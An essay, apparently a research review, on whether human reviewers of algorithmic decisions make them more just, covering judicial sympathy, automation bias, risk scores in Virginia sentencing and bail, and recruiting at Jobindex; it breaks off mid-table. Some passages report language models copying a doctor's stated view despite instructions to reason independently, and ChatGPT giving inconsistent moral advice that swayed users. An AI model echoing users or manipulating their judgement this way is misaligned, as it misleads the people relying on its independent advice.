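Laws allowing medical marijuana exist to relieve suffering, so a judge in the marijuana case could reasonably think it more important to apply the law generously to a man in severe pain. His job and marriage have much less to do with that purpose. In the strip-search case, the student and the robber had suffered the same treatment, and the question was whether the city could search everyone. The student's innocence made her an appealing plaintiff, but it was a poor reason to judge the whole policy differently.

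By the same standard, the mother's illness is a good reason to help the woman in the housing case, but how well the woman describes it is not. An official moved by her letter might be responding to the illness or to the description.

Wistrich and colleagues point out that sympathy can also harm later litigants. A court may read a statute broadly if a sympathetic litigant wins the first close case, which helps those who follow, but if an unsympathetic litigant comes first and loses, the narrow reading may count against them all. They don't object to every departure from strict law, though, because they think it may be sensible for decisions to fit the community's sense of fairness where the law is unclear.

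The most troubling part of the war crimes experiment is that the judges' stated reasons left out the defendant's characteristics. The judges may not have known what influenced them, or they may have known that judges are not supposed to admit such influences. Elena Kagan, for example, said at her Supreme Court confirmation hearing that judging is "law all the way down". Either way, an appeal court could not have corrected an influence that was missing from the written reasons.

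### Caseload and distress

Reviewers may also lose the empathy that justified employing them. Psychologists use the term compassion fatigue for a reduced ability to feel or care about others after long exposure to their suffering. Wistrich and colleagues quote a judge who described the work as "seeing absolute misery passing in front of you day in, day out". They also suggest that judges hear so many apologies that they may stop responding or become cynical.

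Their own results give only limited support to this idea. In the marijuana experiment, judges with more years on the bench were no less affected by the defendant's situation. But Canadian judges who specialised in criminal trials treated the two men almost identically, dismissing the charges against the younger man in 74 per cent of cases and against the older man in 76 per cent. There were only 36 of these judges. They may have grown used to sad stories, or they may have understood the law better and so had less need to rely on their feelings.

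A heavy caseload can make people less likely to help without making them callous. John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973) sent 40 trainee priests and ministers to another building, past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63 per cent stopped to help, compared with 10 per cent of those who thought they were late. The sample was small, but both groups had chosen the same caring profession. Beck and Ranchordás also blame lack of time, among other things, for the decline in compassion towards citizens in public offices.

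Distress seems to be a separate problem from lack of time. The neuroscientists Olga Klimecki and Tania Singer and their colleagues (2014) trained a small group of women to share the feelings of suffering people in videos, and the women felt worse afterwards. The researchers then trained them in compassion, by practising warmth and concern, and their mood improved. If the same holds for reviewers, an office could teach its staff to care about claimants without taking on their distress. But the participants were volunteers watching short videos, and an official who refuses 30 people a day may find warmth harder to maintain.

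Automation could ease the problem or make it worse. Coglianese hopes that software will give officials more time for each person. But if it settles all the simple claims, a higher proportion of the remaining cases will involve illness, debt or bereavement, and an official's job could become more distressing even with fewer cases.

### Empathy written by machines

Language models do not get tired, and people often rate their expressions of empathy highly. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) ran four experiments in which 556 participants judged written replies to people describing personal experiences. The participants rated AI replies as more compassionate than replies from people, including trained crisis-line workers, even when they knew which replies came from AI. However, they were judging replies to someone else, not replies to their own requests for help.

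Beliefs about who wrote a reply can still affect how people receive it. In nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, Rubin and colleagues (2025) told participants that AI-written replies came from either a person or a machine. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had written them. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling or care, and less from those that showed understanding. When people wanted emotional contact, they also tended to choose a human over AI.

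A claimant can feel understood if a reply describes her situation accurately, and a machine can write such a reply. But if the machine's reply is also warm, it may mislead her into believing that someone cares what happens to her. Ranchordás warns that systems designed to imitate human feeling could manipulate citizens and officials, although she sees value in software that takes account of people's circumstances.

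Feeling understood or cared about does not get the woman her housing support. Ranchordás gives an example of an empathic official letter, in which the authority says it is "certainly sympathetic and understanding of your desire to relocate". A human official could send that sentence to everyone she refused. A language model could write the woman a kinder and more detailed message about her mother and still apply the six-month rule without exception, much as the models in Katz and Zamir's experiments followed the law when told to. The woman would be better off with a brusque official who noticed that the rule did not fit carers and granted her claim.

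## How a machine's recommendation changes the reviewer's judgement

Even an official who sympathises with carers may refuse the woman's claim if the screen shows a recommendation to refuse before the official opens the file. Reviewers are supposed to test the machine's output against their own judgement, but seeing the output first can shape that judgement.

A machine's recommendation can change a reviewer's judgement in at least four ways. Anchoring means that a first estimate influences later ones, so an official who starts from a risk score of 17 out of 20 may become suspicious of a file that would not otherwise have worried her. Automation bias makes her check less because she assumes the software has already checked the file. With selective adherence, she follows advice only when it fits what she already believes. An official who disapproves of people leaving their jobs, for example,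 might accept a recommendation to refuse a claim but question one to pay it. Finally, she may use a recommendation to avoid choosing between helping someone in debt and applying a rule her manager expects her to apply.

All four could lead to the same refusal, but they need different remedies. Hiding the recommendation until the official has written down her own view should reduce anchoring, but it would not change a prejudice she already had.

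### Experts and wrong advice

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. The clearest experimental estimate of the bias in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, comes from a study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers classified about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell less, from 82 to 46 per cent. These figures do not predict error rates in practice, because few hospitals would keep a system that was wrong so often.

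Wrong advice also affects how people judge other people. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked participants to judge defendants in simulated criminal cases. Some saw advice from a supposed AI system before giving their own judgement, and others saw it afterwards. Incorrect advice made the judgements less accurate, particularly when it came first.

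Language models can have the same effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians trained in AI. Those who received error-free recommendations from a language model scored 84.9 per cent on diagnostic accuracy, while those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

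*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a breast imaging simulation that comes closer to a reviewer's task, because it separated reading the evidence from deciding what to do about it. When a language model gave trainee doctors a wrong estimate, they changed the patient's management to follow it in 19.4 per cent of the cases where they had classified the image correctly. The reverse, a wrong classification with the right management, occurred in only 4.3 per cent of evaluations. A housing official could similarly understand a file and still leave the decision to the software.

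### Forming a view first

One remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Psychologists call this a form of cognitive forcing, and *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reported that such techniques can reduce overreliance on AI. A trial published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026 found no such benefit.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. They told the physicians that the system had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but then made it fail in stages. Its recommendations were right for 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the ten after that and none of the last ten. As an extra clue to the failure,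 the last ten sounds came with pictures of different recordings. Half the physicians saw the recommendation before classifying each sound. The others classified the sound first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

Average accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. The system's advice was wrong in every case in the last block, so the physicians did resist it to some extent. But those who gave their own answer before seeing the advice did worse in that block, with 52 per cent correct compared with 65 per cent for the others. Their unaided answers had not become significantly less accurate, so they must have abandoned correct answers after seeing wrong advice. Afterwards, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

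Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the machine. Among physicians who answered first, confidence in their initial answers fell sooner than trust in the machine.

Deferring to a machine could seem reasonable to a reviewer who believes it is more accurate. If a physician is right 80 per cent of the time, a machine is right 96 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated, only the physician will be right in 3.2 per cent of cases (0.80 × 0.04) and only the machine in 19.2 per cent (0.20 × 0.96). The machine is therefore right in six out of seven disagreements, and a physician who believes the 96 per cent figure should usually defer.

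By the same calculation, the physician and the machine would disagree in about 22 per cent of cases if the figure were true, but in 80 per cent if the machine were always wrong. The physician should therefore watch how often they disagree. A single disagreement suggests that the physician is mistaken, but a long run of them suggests that the machine has broken down, which a reviewer who considers each case separately can easily miss.

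The trial does not show that forming a view first is harmful in general. Each group had only 24 people, 18 of the 48 were final-year medical students, and nobody examined a real patient. Other research favours the technique. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, physicians and lay people both deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own judgement. These findings may be compatible, because forming a view first can keep a reviewer from anchoring on the machine's recommendation, but she still has to decide what to do when the machine disagrees with her.

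If an official tells a language model what she thinks before asking for its opinion, the model may repeat her view instead of giving an independent one. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes a trial in which the model often copied the doctor, despite instructions to reason independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the doctor's three initial diagnoses all matched the model's in 48 per cent of cases when the model answered second, but in only 3 per cent when it answered first.

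### Which errors reviewers correct

A reviewer can change many recommendations without necessarily improving them. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, more than half of them students at ETH Zurich, to predict how American high school students had done in a national maths test. Each prediction was a percentile, the student's rank on a scale of 100. Participants saw nine facts about each student and a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers chose the recommendations so that the model's and the person's never differed by more than two percentiles. One group had to accept the recommendation, while the other could change it.

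Participants who could change recommendations did so 63 per cent of the time. They were more confident in their final predictions than the group that had to accept the recommendations, although their average error was slightly larger, at 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4.

Participants did worst with the recommendations that most needed correcting. Sele and Chugunova counted an error as large if the recommendation was at least 26 percentiles from the truth. Participants adjusted 60 per cent of the recommendations with large errors and 64 per cent of the others. When they made an adjustment, it averaged 9.6 percentiles for the recommendations with large errors and 11.3 for the others. They adjusted the model's advice as often as human advice, but by slightly less, which is a mild form of automation bias.

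Part of the explanation may be that participants saw the same nine facts as the model. Nothing in the profile showed when a student had done far better than those facts suggested. The child protection workers in Allegheny County, by contrast, had other information to check a score against. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues more generally that, in medicine, a second reader makes patients safer only if the two readers do not fail on the same cases for the same reasons.

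Participants corrected large errors less often than small ones. Having the same information as the model would explain equal rates of correction, but not a lower rate for large errors. Participants also tended to leave very high and very low recommendations unchanged, perhaps because they assumed there was a good reason for an extreme prediction. If officials react in the same way, a reviewer may check a claimant's very high fraud score less carefully than a middling one.

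### Hiring and lending with a discriminatory system

The experiments above tested whether people notice factual errors. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist advice that they had a moral reason to distrust.

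The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play the part of job or loan applicants. They tested how well the applicants would work by having them add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They tested whether applicants would repay a loan by lending each one 100 units of experimental money, which became 300, and letting the applicant decide how much to return. The researchers then trained software to predict who would do well. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

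In the main experiment, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. A third of them chose without advice, a third had advice from the fair system and a third had advice from the generic one. The advice was a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. Participants earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told those with the fair system that relying on it would prevent this.

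The warning made no detectable difference. Participants were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one, but they followed neither very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, barely above chance. Gaudeul and colleagues see this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice even when it would help. Most participants would have earned more by following either system.

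Yet this weak influence was enough to change who lost out. Without advice, participants favoured women over otherwise similar men. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the generic system it turned into discrimination against women. On nationality, participants without advice favoured Germans, and the fair system did not reduce this bias. Those who used the generic system discriminated against Italians. A reviewer may usually make up her own mind while the advice still determines which group does worse across hundreds of decisions.

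Participants seem to have had little idea how much the AI influenced them. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a longer report on the same research, Gaudeul and colleagues say participants rated the two systems as equally fair, despite what they had been told about them. Participants who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. An office therefore cannot find out how much a system influences its reviewers just by asking them.

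The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals. They distinguished between their own biases, their company's and society's, and thought they were better than AI at judging cases individually. But they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software.

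The interviews cannot explain the choices in the experiment, because its participants had no employer to please. But they suggest that the problem could be worse in a real workplace, where a professional who noticed that a system discriminated might still follow it if its advice matched what the company seemed to want.

The experiment was also limited because participants knew only six things about each applicant and never met one, so they had little chance to use the judgement of individual cases that they valued in themselves. Some may have paid little attention to the explanation of the software. Still, the researchers had told them about the moral problem, so they did not have to discover it themselves. Their indifference to it is hard to reconcile with the hope that a human reviewer will stop a machine from discriminating.

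### Advice that fits a prejudice

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overrode the fair system to suit their own preferences and followed the generic one more often when it matched those preferences. The second claim describes selective adherence, but their own analysis gives it little support. If people had followed the advice mainly when it matched their preferences, those preferences would have predicted their choices more strongly with the generic system than without advice. Instead, preferences mattered about equally in all three groups, so the software neither removed nor strengthened participants' biases.

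Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested selective adherence more directly in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. In an experiment with 904 people in the Netherlands, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group. This was equally true whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. The pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants. They ran this second experiment shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and they think the pattern was absent because the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

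It can be hard to tell selective adherence from good sense. In *"Just like I thought"*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found that police officers trusted AI recommendations more when these confirmed their professional judgement. An experienced officer's disagreement with a machine is some evidence that the machine is wrong, so trusting it less can be reasonable. The same habit is harmful when the officer's initial view comes from prejudice. A housing official who thinks that people who give up their jobs are workshy will feel that a recommendation to refuse one of them confirms her experience, and she and her manager may both be unable to tell whether it reflects experience or prejudice.

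Selective adherence can be worse than following the software every time. An official who accepts harsh recommendations for claimants she dislikes and overrides them for the rest treats similar claimants differently, even if the software did not. She can also point to the software to justify each refusal.

### Two scores for the same applicant

Most of these experiments took place outside people's normal work. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied real admissions decisions at a selective American university in 2022. Their results are more favourable to human judgement.

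The researchers built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission with about equal accuracy. One was trained on one year of past decisions and the other on two. Because of this small difference, 73 per cent of applicants received different scores from the two models on a scale from 1 to 10. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers chose at random which model's score to show the admissions officers. If the models gave an applicant a 5 and a 7, chance alone determined which score the officers saw.

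Lee and colleagues call the effect on decisions "algorithmic sensitivity" and define it as

AS = E[*Y*(*H*) − *Y*(*L*)],

where *Y* is 1 if the university admits the applicant and 0 if it does not, *H* is the higher of the two scores and *L* is the lower. E stands for the average over all applicants whose scores differ. If officers simply followed the score, the result would be well above zero. If the choice of model made no difference to their decisions, it would be zero.

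The estimated effect was 0.42 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.21), and it did not grow consistently as the gap between the scores widened. Lee and colleagues say the data rule out effects of more than about one percentage point. However, the university admitted only about 4 per cent of these applicants, so an extra percentage point would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The experiment therefore rules out reviewers mechanically following the score, but not an influence large enough to matter to some applicants.

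The result may be near zero because the officers gave the score little weight, or because they took it seriously but ignored small differences. Lee and colleagues cannot tell which. They also note that the score was a rough signal to help officers direct their attention, not a recommendation to admit or reject. The officers were experienced and had essays and recommendation letters to read, so the result may not hold for reviewers with less experience or information.

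### From diagnosis to moral judgement

Researchers can count a physician's mistakes in detecting heart murmurs because a recorded heart sound either contains a murmur or doesn't. They have no similar way to check whether a carer should wait six months for housing support. Diagnostic experiments can show that people abandon their conclusions, overlook evidence and lose confidence in themselves. These effects matter because a reviewer needs to get the facts right before she can judge what to do about them. But the experiments cannot show how readily she would give up a moral conviction.

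An official reviewing a claim might hold on to her own judgement more firmly than the physicians did. They had been told that the machine was 96 per cent accurate, and nobody can quote such a figure for moral judgements. Many people who would accept a doctor's word about their heart would think it odd to accept someone else's word about what is right. On the other hand, the official has fewer chances to discover that the machine's advice was bad, because she may never hear what happened to a claimant she refused, whereas a physician may learn of a mistake when the patient becomes ill.

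Lee and colleagues' measure is useful here because it doesn't require a correct answer. Researchers could give officials the same moral case with different advice and see whether their decisions changed. A large change would be a bad sign if the advice contained no new reasons. No change would be harder to interpret, since an official who ignored both the advice and the claimant's letter would get the same result.

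In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl asked people whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, after showing them advice from ChatGPT that argued for or against it. The advice shifted people's judgements even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its influence. ChatGPT had given both answers at different times, so people's moral views depended partly on which answer they saw. The participants were members of the public considering an imaginary emergency, so a trained official with a familiar kind of case might be harder to sway.

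### Handing over an unwelcome choice

People sometimes accept a machine's moral judgement because they would rather not make one themselves. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, gave participants a choice between two real donations: five dollars for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria, or seven dollars for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The researchers carried out one in ten of the decisions. Some participants could instead hand the choice to another participant, and others could hand it to an AI system they knew almost nothing about. Those who handed it over would never learn the outcome.

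In the first study, with 800 participants, 17 per cent handed the choice to the AI when they could, compared with 6.75 per cent who handed it to a person. In a second study with larger samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8 and 18.3 per cent. This is surprising because people usually say in surveys and hypothetical scenarios that they don't want machines to make moral decisions. They seem to mind less when the decision would otherwise fall to them.

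Hüholt and Szech think people delegate partly to get rid of responsibility. In the second study, they told some participants that the donation was only hypothetical. Participants delegated to the AI more often when the money was real (29.7 per cent, against 25.9 per cent when it was hypothetical) and to a person less often (15.9 against 20.7 per cent). Those who delegated also felt less responsible, especially if they had delegated to the AI. Delegation was more common among participants who found the decision very difficult (41 per cent) than among those who found it very easy (17 per cent).

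People may also have persuaded themselves that the machine was good at moral decisions. Participants who could delegate to the AI rated its abilities at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate only to a person rated the AI at 2.47 in both cases. Since the researchers assigned the conditions at random, the real stakes seem to have improved opinions of the AI among people who could delegate to it, for whom a good opinion was convenient.

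The difference is small, though, and most people in every condition made the choice themselves. The reasons people gave also suggest a different explanation. In the first study, 44 per cent of those who chose the AI said it would make a better decision, and only 19 per cent mentioned handing over responsibility, compared with 44 per cent of those who chose a person. Some participants may have believed that a computer would compare two charities better than they could.

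When software recommends refusing a housing application, the official can delegate the decision by agreeing, even if she has no formal option to delegate. Her signature will look the same as if she had thought hard about the applicant's situation. Judging by the donation experiments, she would be most tempted to do this in difficult cases, where ethical judgement is most needed. Danaher might welcome the relief this gives her when every option would wrong someone, but the official may also feel it when the choice is merely unpleasant and a lawful exception is available.

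Handing a decision to a machine can also make it easier to do something wrong on purpose. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so they could earn more by lying. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Only 12 to 16 per cent were honest when they could instead give a machine a general goal, somewhere between maximising accuracy and maximising profit, which let them get it to cheat without telling it to lie. The closer parallel is with the reviewer's manager, because a reviewer receives a recommendation and does not set the machine's goals. The manager could tell the software to reduce spending and leave it to choose which claimants to refuse.

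## Whether overriding the machine makes decisions more just

An official who forms her own view may still be wrong. She corrects an injustice if she overrides the recommendation to refuse the carer's housing claim, but she is unfair to everyone else in the queue if she overrides the next refusal because that claimant reminds her of her brother. Human review makes decisions more just only if the good overrides outweigh the bad ones. Researchers therefore need a way to tell them apart, which is hard even in criminal courts, where records are detailed.

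### Young defendants in Virginia

In the 1990s, Virginia set a goal of keeping a quarter of its nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. From 2002, courts across the state used a risk score to choose them. Before sentencing someone for a drug, theft or fraud offence, a judge received a checklist with points for past convictions, unemployment, youth and other characteristics that predict reoffending. If the total was low enough, the front sheet recommended an alternative such as probation, but the judge was free to ignore the recommendation.

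Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the score had some influence on judges. Defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than defendants just above it, although the two groups were otherwise alike. But judges followed only 44 per cent of the recommendations for an alternative punishment.

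Judges departed from the score most clearly over age. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, while having been in jail or prison five or more times added only nine. Yet among defendants with the same score and recommended sentence, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare those under 23. This is a large difference for high-risk defendants, since judges spared only 16 per cent of them overall.

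If the purpose of a sentence is to prevent crime by locking up the people most likely to reoffend, these judges were releasing the wrong people, some of whom probably went on to commit crimes that a jail term would have prevented. Stevenson and Doleac found that, for defendants near the cutoff, incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing.

If a sentence should also reflect blame, the same leniency looks like good judgement. Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, point out that impulsiveness and susceptibility to peer pressure make young people more likely to offend but less culpable when they do. For this reason the US Supreme Court has barred the death penalty for offenders under 18 (*Roper v. Simmons*, 2005) and mandatory life sentences without parole for them (*Miller v. Alabama*, 2012). Stevenson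 and Slobogin argue that the reasoning still applies after someone turns 18. They also worry that a judge who sees only the label "high risk" may take it as a sign of bad character when it mainly reflects the defendant's youth.

There is some evidence that the Virginia judges departed from the official risk score partly because they had aims other than predicting reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac built their own risk score to test whether the judges departed from the official one because they knew more about who would reoffend, and found no sign of this. Judges were also more lenient to women and unemployed people. Stevenson and Doleac think the judges may have been reluctant to separate mothers from their children, or have felt sympathy for people who broke the law because they were poor. In the version published in 2024, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, they describe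 the departures as "suggestive of alternative objectives".

The evidence about motives is indirect, though. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas, often after a prosecutor had agreed to the sentence, so some of the leniency may have come from prosecutors. And if leniency to young people is ethical judgement, many courts do not seem to exercise it. Stevenson and Slobogin cite a review of about 60 studies in which 57 per cent found that older offenders received shorter sentences and 40 per cent found that they received longer ones.

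The judges' discretion protected young defendants from most of the score's effect. According to the 2019 version, introducing the score raised their chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, whereas following it in every case would have raised it by 15. But the judges' discretion was harsh on many others. They jailed or imprisoned more than half of the people whom the score recommended sparing, and according to the 2024 version, strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall.

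### Black defendants and the same discretion

Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) compares defendants who had the same risk score, recommended sentence and judge. Those under 23 received sentences about 23 per cent shorter than older defendants. Black defendants received sentences about 12 per cent longer than others, a use of judges' discretion that is much harder to defend.

These findings are statistically alike, since in each case a personal characteristic changes the sentence after the researchers have allowed for the score. Statistics cannot show that one is mercy and the other prejudice. That requires a moral argument, which is easy to make here because immaturity, unlike skin colour, affects how much someone is to blame.

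The evidence is less clear on whether introducing the score worsened racial disparities. The 2019 version found no change across the state. But in the half of courts where the score seemed to influence judges most, sentences for Black defendants rose by about 17 per cent relative to those for white defendants. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient to high-scoring white defendants than to Black defendants with the same score. Another 2019 abstract of the study, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), reports that judges followed recommendations for leniency more often when the defendant was white. The 2024 abstract does not mention race, and the appendix again shows no clear statewide change.

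It is also unclear whether following the score would have helped. The appendix simulates several versions of full compliance. In one, sentences for Black defendants rise by about 18 per cent relative to others, while in another they fall slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. The result depends largely on what the state does with low-risk people who would otherwise have gone to prison.

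Yi-Jen Ho's study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions, summarised in Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, also found that judges disproportionately denied low-risk Black defendants alternatives to jail. About 14 per cent of offenders reoffended when judges followed a recommendation for an alternative punishment, compared with almost 26 per cent when judges jailed the offender instead. Ho concludes that following the software reduces reoffending. But judges may have jailed the people who seemed most likely to reoffend, in which case the higher figure would partly reflect the judges' good predictions.

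Ho also sees a benefit in the software narrowing the gap between men's and women's sentences, because he regards leniency to women as a bias. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that this leniency may come from concern for children. Both could be right about different judges, and a table of sentences would not show which motive a judge had.

### Bail judges and a single aim

Some of this ambiguity disappears if the law gives judges only one aim. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city, where judges decide whether defendants go home or stay in jail before trial. By law, these judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime. They receive two risk scores, a recommendation and information the algorithm does not use, such as a detailed description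 of the charges.

A judge may override the algorithm without disagreeing with its predictions. If she values liberty more than its designers did, she might rank defendants exactly as the algorithm does but release more of them. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate:

Δ*M* = *M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm)

*M*(judge) is the share of the defendants the judge released who missed court or were rearrested. *M*(algorithm) is what that share would have been if she had released the same number of people, starting with those who had the lowest scores. If Δ*M* is above zero, her overrides made the decisions less accurate.

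Nobody can observe *M*(algorithm) directly, because judges jailed some of the people whom the algorithm would have released. The data therefore don't show whether those people would have missed court. If the researchers had simply assumed that none or all of them would have, they could have concluded only that between 0 and 98 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

The researchers got a more precise answer by using the court's almost random assignment of cases, which meant that each judge saw similar defendants. Suppose, with invented figures, that judges who release 80 per cent of low-scoring defendants find that 10 per cent of those they release miss court or get rearrested, and that the figure is 11 per cent for judges who release 90 per cent. If the trend continues, it would be about 12 per cent for a judge who released all low-scoring defendants. The researchers repeated this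 for many score cutoffs to estimate the algorithm's results at each judge's release rate. The method depends on the trend continuing, but other ways of estimating it gave similar results.

On average, the judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent made overrides no better than random. Angelova and colleagues found that the remaining 10 per cent did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

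The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to warning signs that court staff had noted. They also overreacted after hearing about a defendant arrested for serious violence while on release, detaining more low-risk people with no detectable gain in accuracy. A vivid case can evidently make a judge too harsh as well as too sympathetic.

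The better judges had similar backgrounds, politics and experience to the others, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey about when to require money for bail, they put more weight on a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the worse judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The better judges were also more likely to release defendants on condition that they got treatment or counselling.

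This is encouraging for supporters of human review, because the judges who improved on the algorithm were the ones who paid attention to people's circumstances. But the evidence is only suggestive, and it concerns understanding more than compassion. A judge who realises that a man missed court because of mental illness can predict his behaviour better even without caring what happens to him.

The study also defines a good override narrowly. If a judge released a high-risk 19-year-old because he seemed less to blame, and he missed his court date, her mercy would count as an error. Angelova and colleagues found similar results for defendants of different ages, races and levels of education, so hidden mercy towards one of these groups probably doesn't explain why so many judges did badly. They acknowledge that their method would be hard to apply to sentencing or college admissions, where decision-makers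 may pursue several aims.

Comparing judges at their own release rates also sets aside the main moral question in bail, which is how many people to jail before trial to prevent one crime. The 90 per cent figure therefore shows that most of these judges predicted badly, not that they had bad values. But bad predictions matter morally too, because a judge who detains the wrong person has jailed someone who would have come back to court.

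### Recruiters and gender balance

Employers may want a fair choice of candidates as well as an accurate one. *Human, Algorithm, or Both* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) compares recruiters and software at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for candidates to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, they have started with a list of 100 candidates produced by software that compares the text of job advertisements and CVs. Recruiters can choose people from the list and then search for more, or skip the list and only run their own searches. The results hide candidates' names, photographs and gender.

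The study covered 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. Kaya and Bogers calculated the proportion of women in the database who were selected and divided it by the same proportion for men. A ratio below 1 means that women were less likely than men to be selected.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Software alone (top of its list) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
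| Recruiters who used the list, all candidates | 0.854 |
| Recruiters who used the list, candidates from the list | 0.791 |
| Recruiters who used the list, candidates from later searches | 0.876 |

Recruiters who used the software came closer to equal treatment than either the software alone or recruiters working without it. Similarly, in the child-protection trial in Colorado, a score helped teams that did not simply follow it. In the European Commission's experiment, by contrast, professionals overrode a fair system to suit their own preferences.

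However, recruiters decided when to use the list, partly according to the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed. For the vacancies where they used it, the software's top choices were also slightly more balanced than usual, at 0.710. The type of vacancy may therefore explain some of the difference between recruiters who used the list and those who didn't, but it cannot easily explain why recruiters chose a more balanced group from the list (0.791) than the software had put at the top.

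It is also unclear why recruiters who could not see gender reduced a gender gap. Kaya and Bogers think closer attention led to fairer choices. When recruiters used the list, the ratio was 0.734 for the CVs that appeared on their screens, 0.783 for those they opened and 0.854 for the people they contacted. The recruiters may also have wanted a varied shortlist, consciously or not, or they may have understood better than the software which experience suits a job. The software may have learned a bias from a time when recruiters could see names and photographs.

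A balanced list is not necessarily just. The overall ratio compares women and men across the whole database, whether or not they are qualified for the vacancy. If few women have trained as electricians, a recruiter who contacts few women about an electrician's job may be treating everyone fairly, although earlier discrimination could explain the shortage. Even among people with childcare CVs, about 64 per cent of whom were women, recruiters contacted women at 0.73 times the rate for men. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been trying to compensate for the shortage of men in such jobs. People would disagree about whether that was a correction or discrimination.

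### How many good overrides it takes

None of these studies counts just and unjust decisions directly. A hypothetical example shows why such a count would matter. Suppose that software makes 10,000 decisions, of which 200 are unjust. The reviewer can see the facts that make the decision unjust in 100 of those cases. She notices them in 40 cases and acts in half of those, so she corrects 20 unjust decisions.

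She also looks at the 9,800 sound decisions. If she wrongly overturns just 1 per cent of them, she creates 98 new injustices, and the total rises from 200 to 278. Of her 118 overrides, 20 are justified, or about one in six.

The result changes with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Injustices before review | Corrected | Created | Injustices after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 200 | 20 | 98 | 278 |
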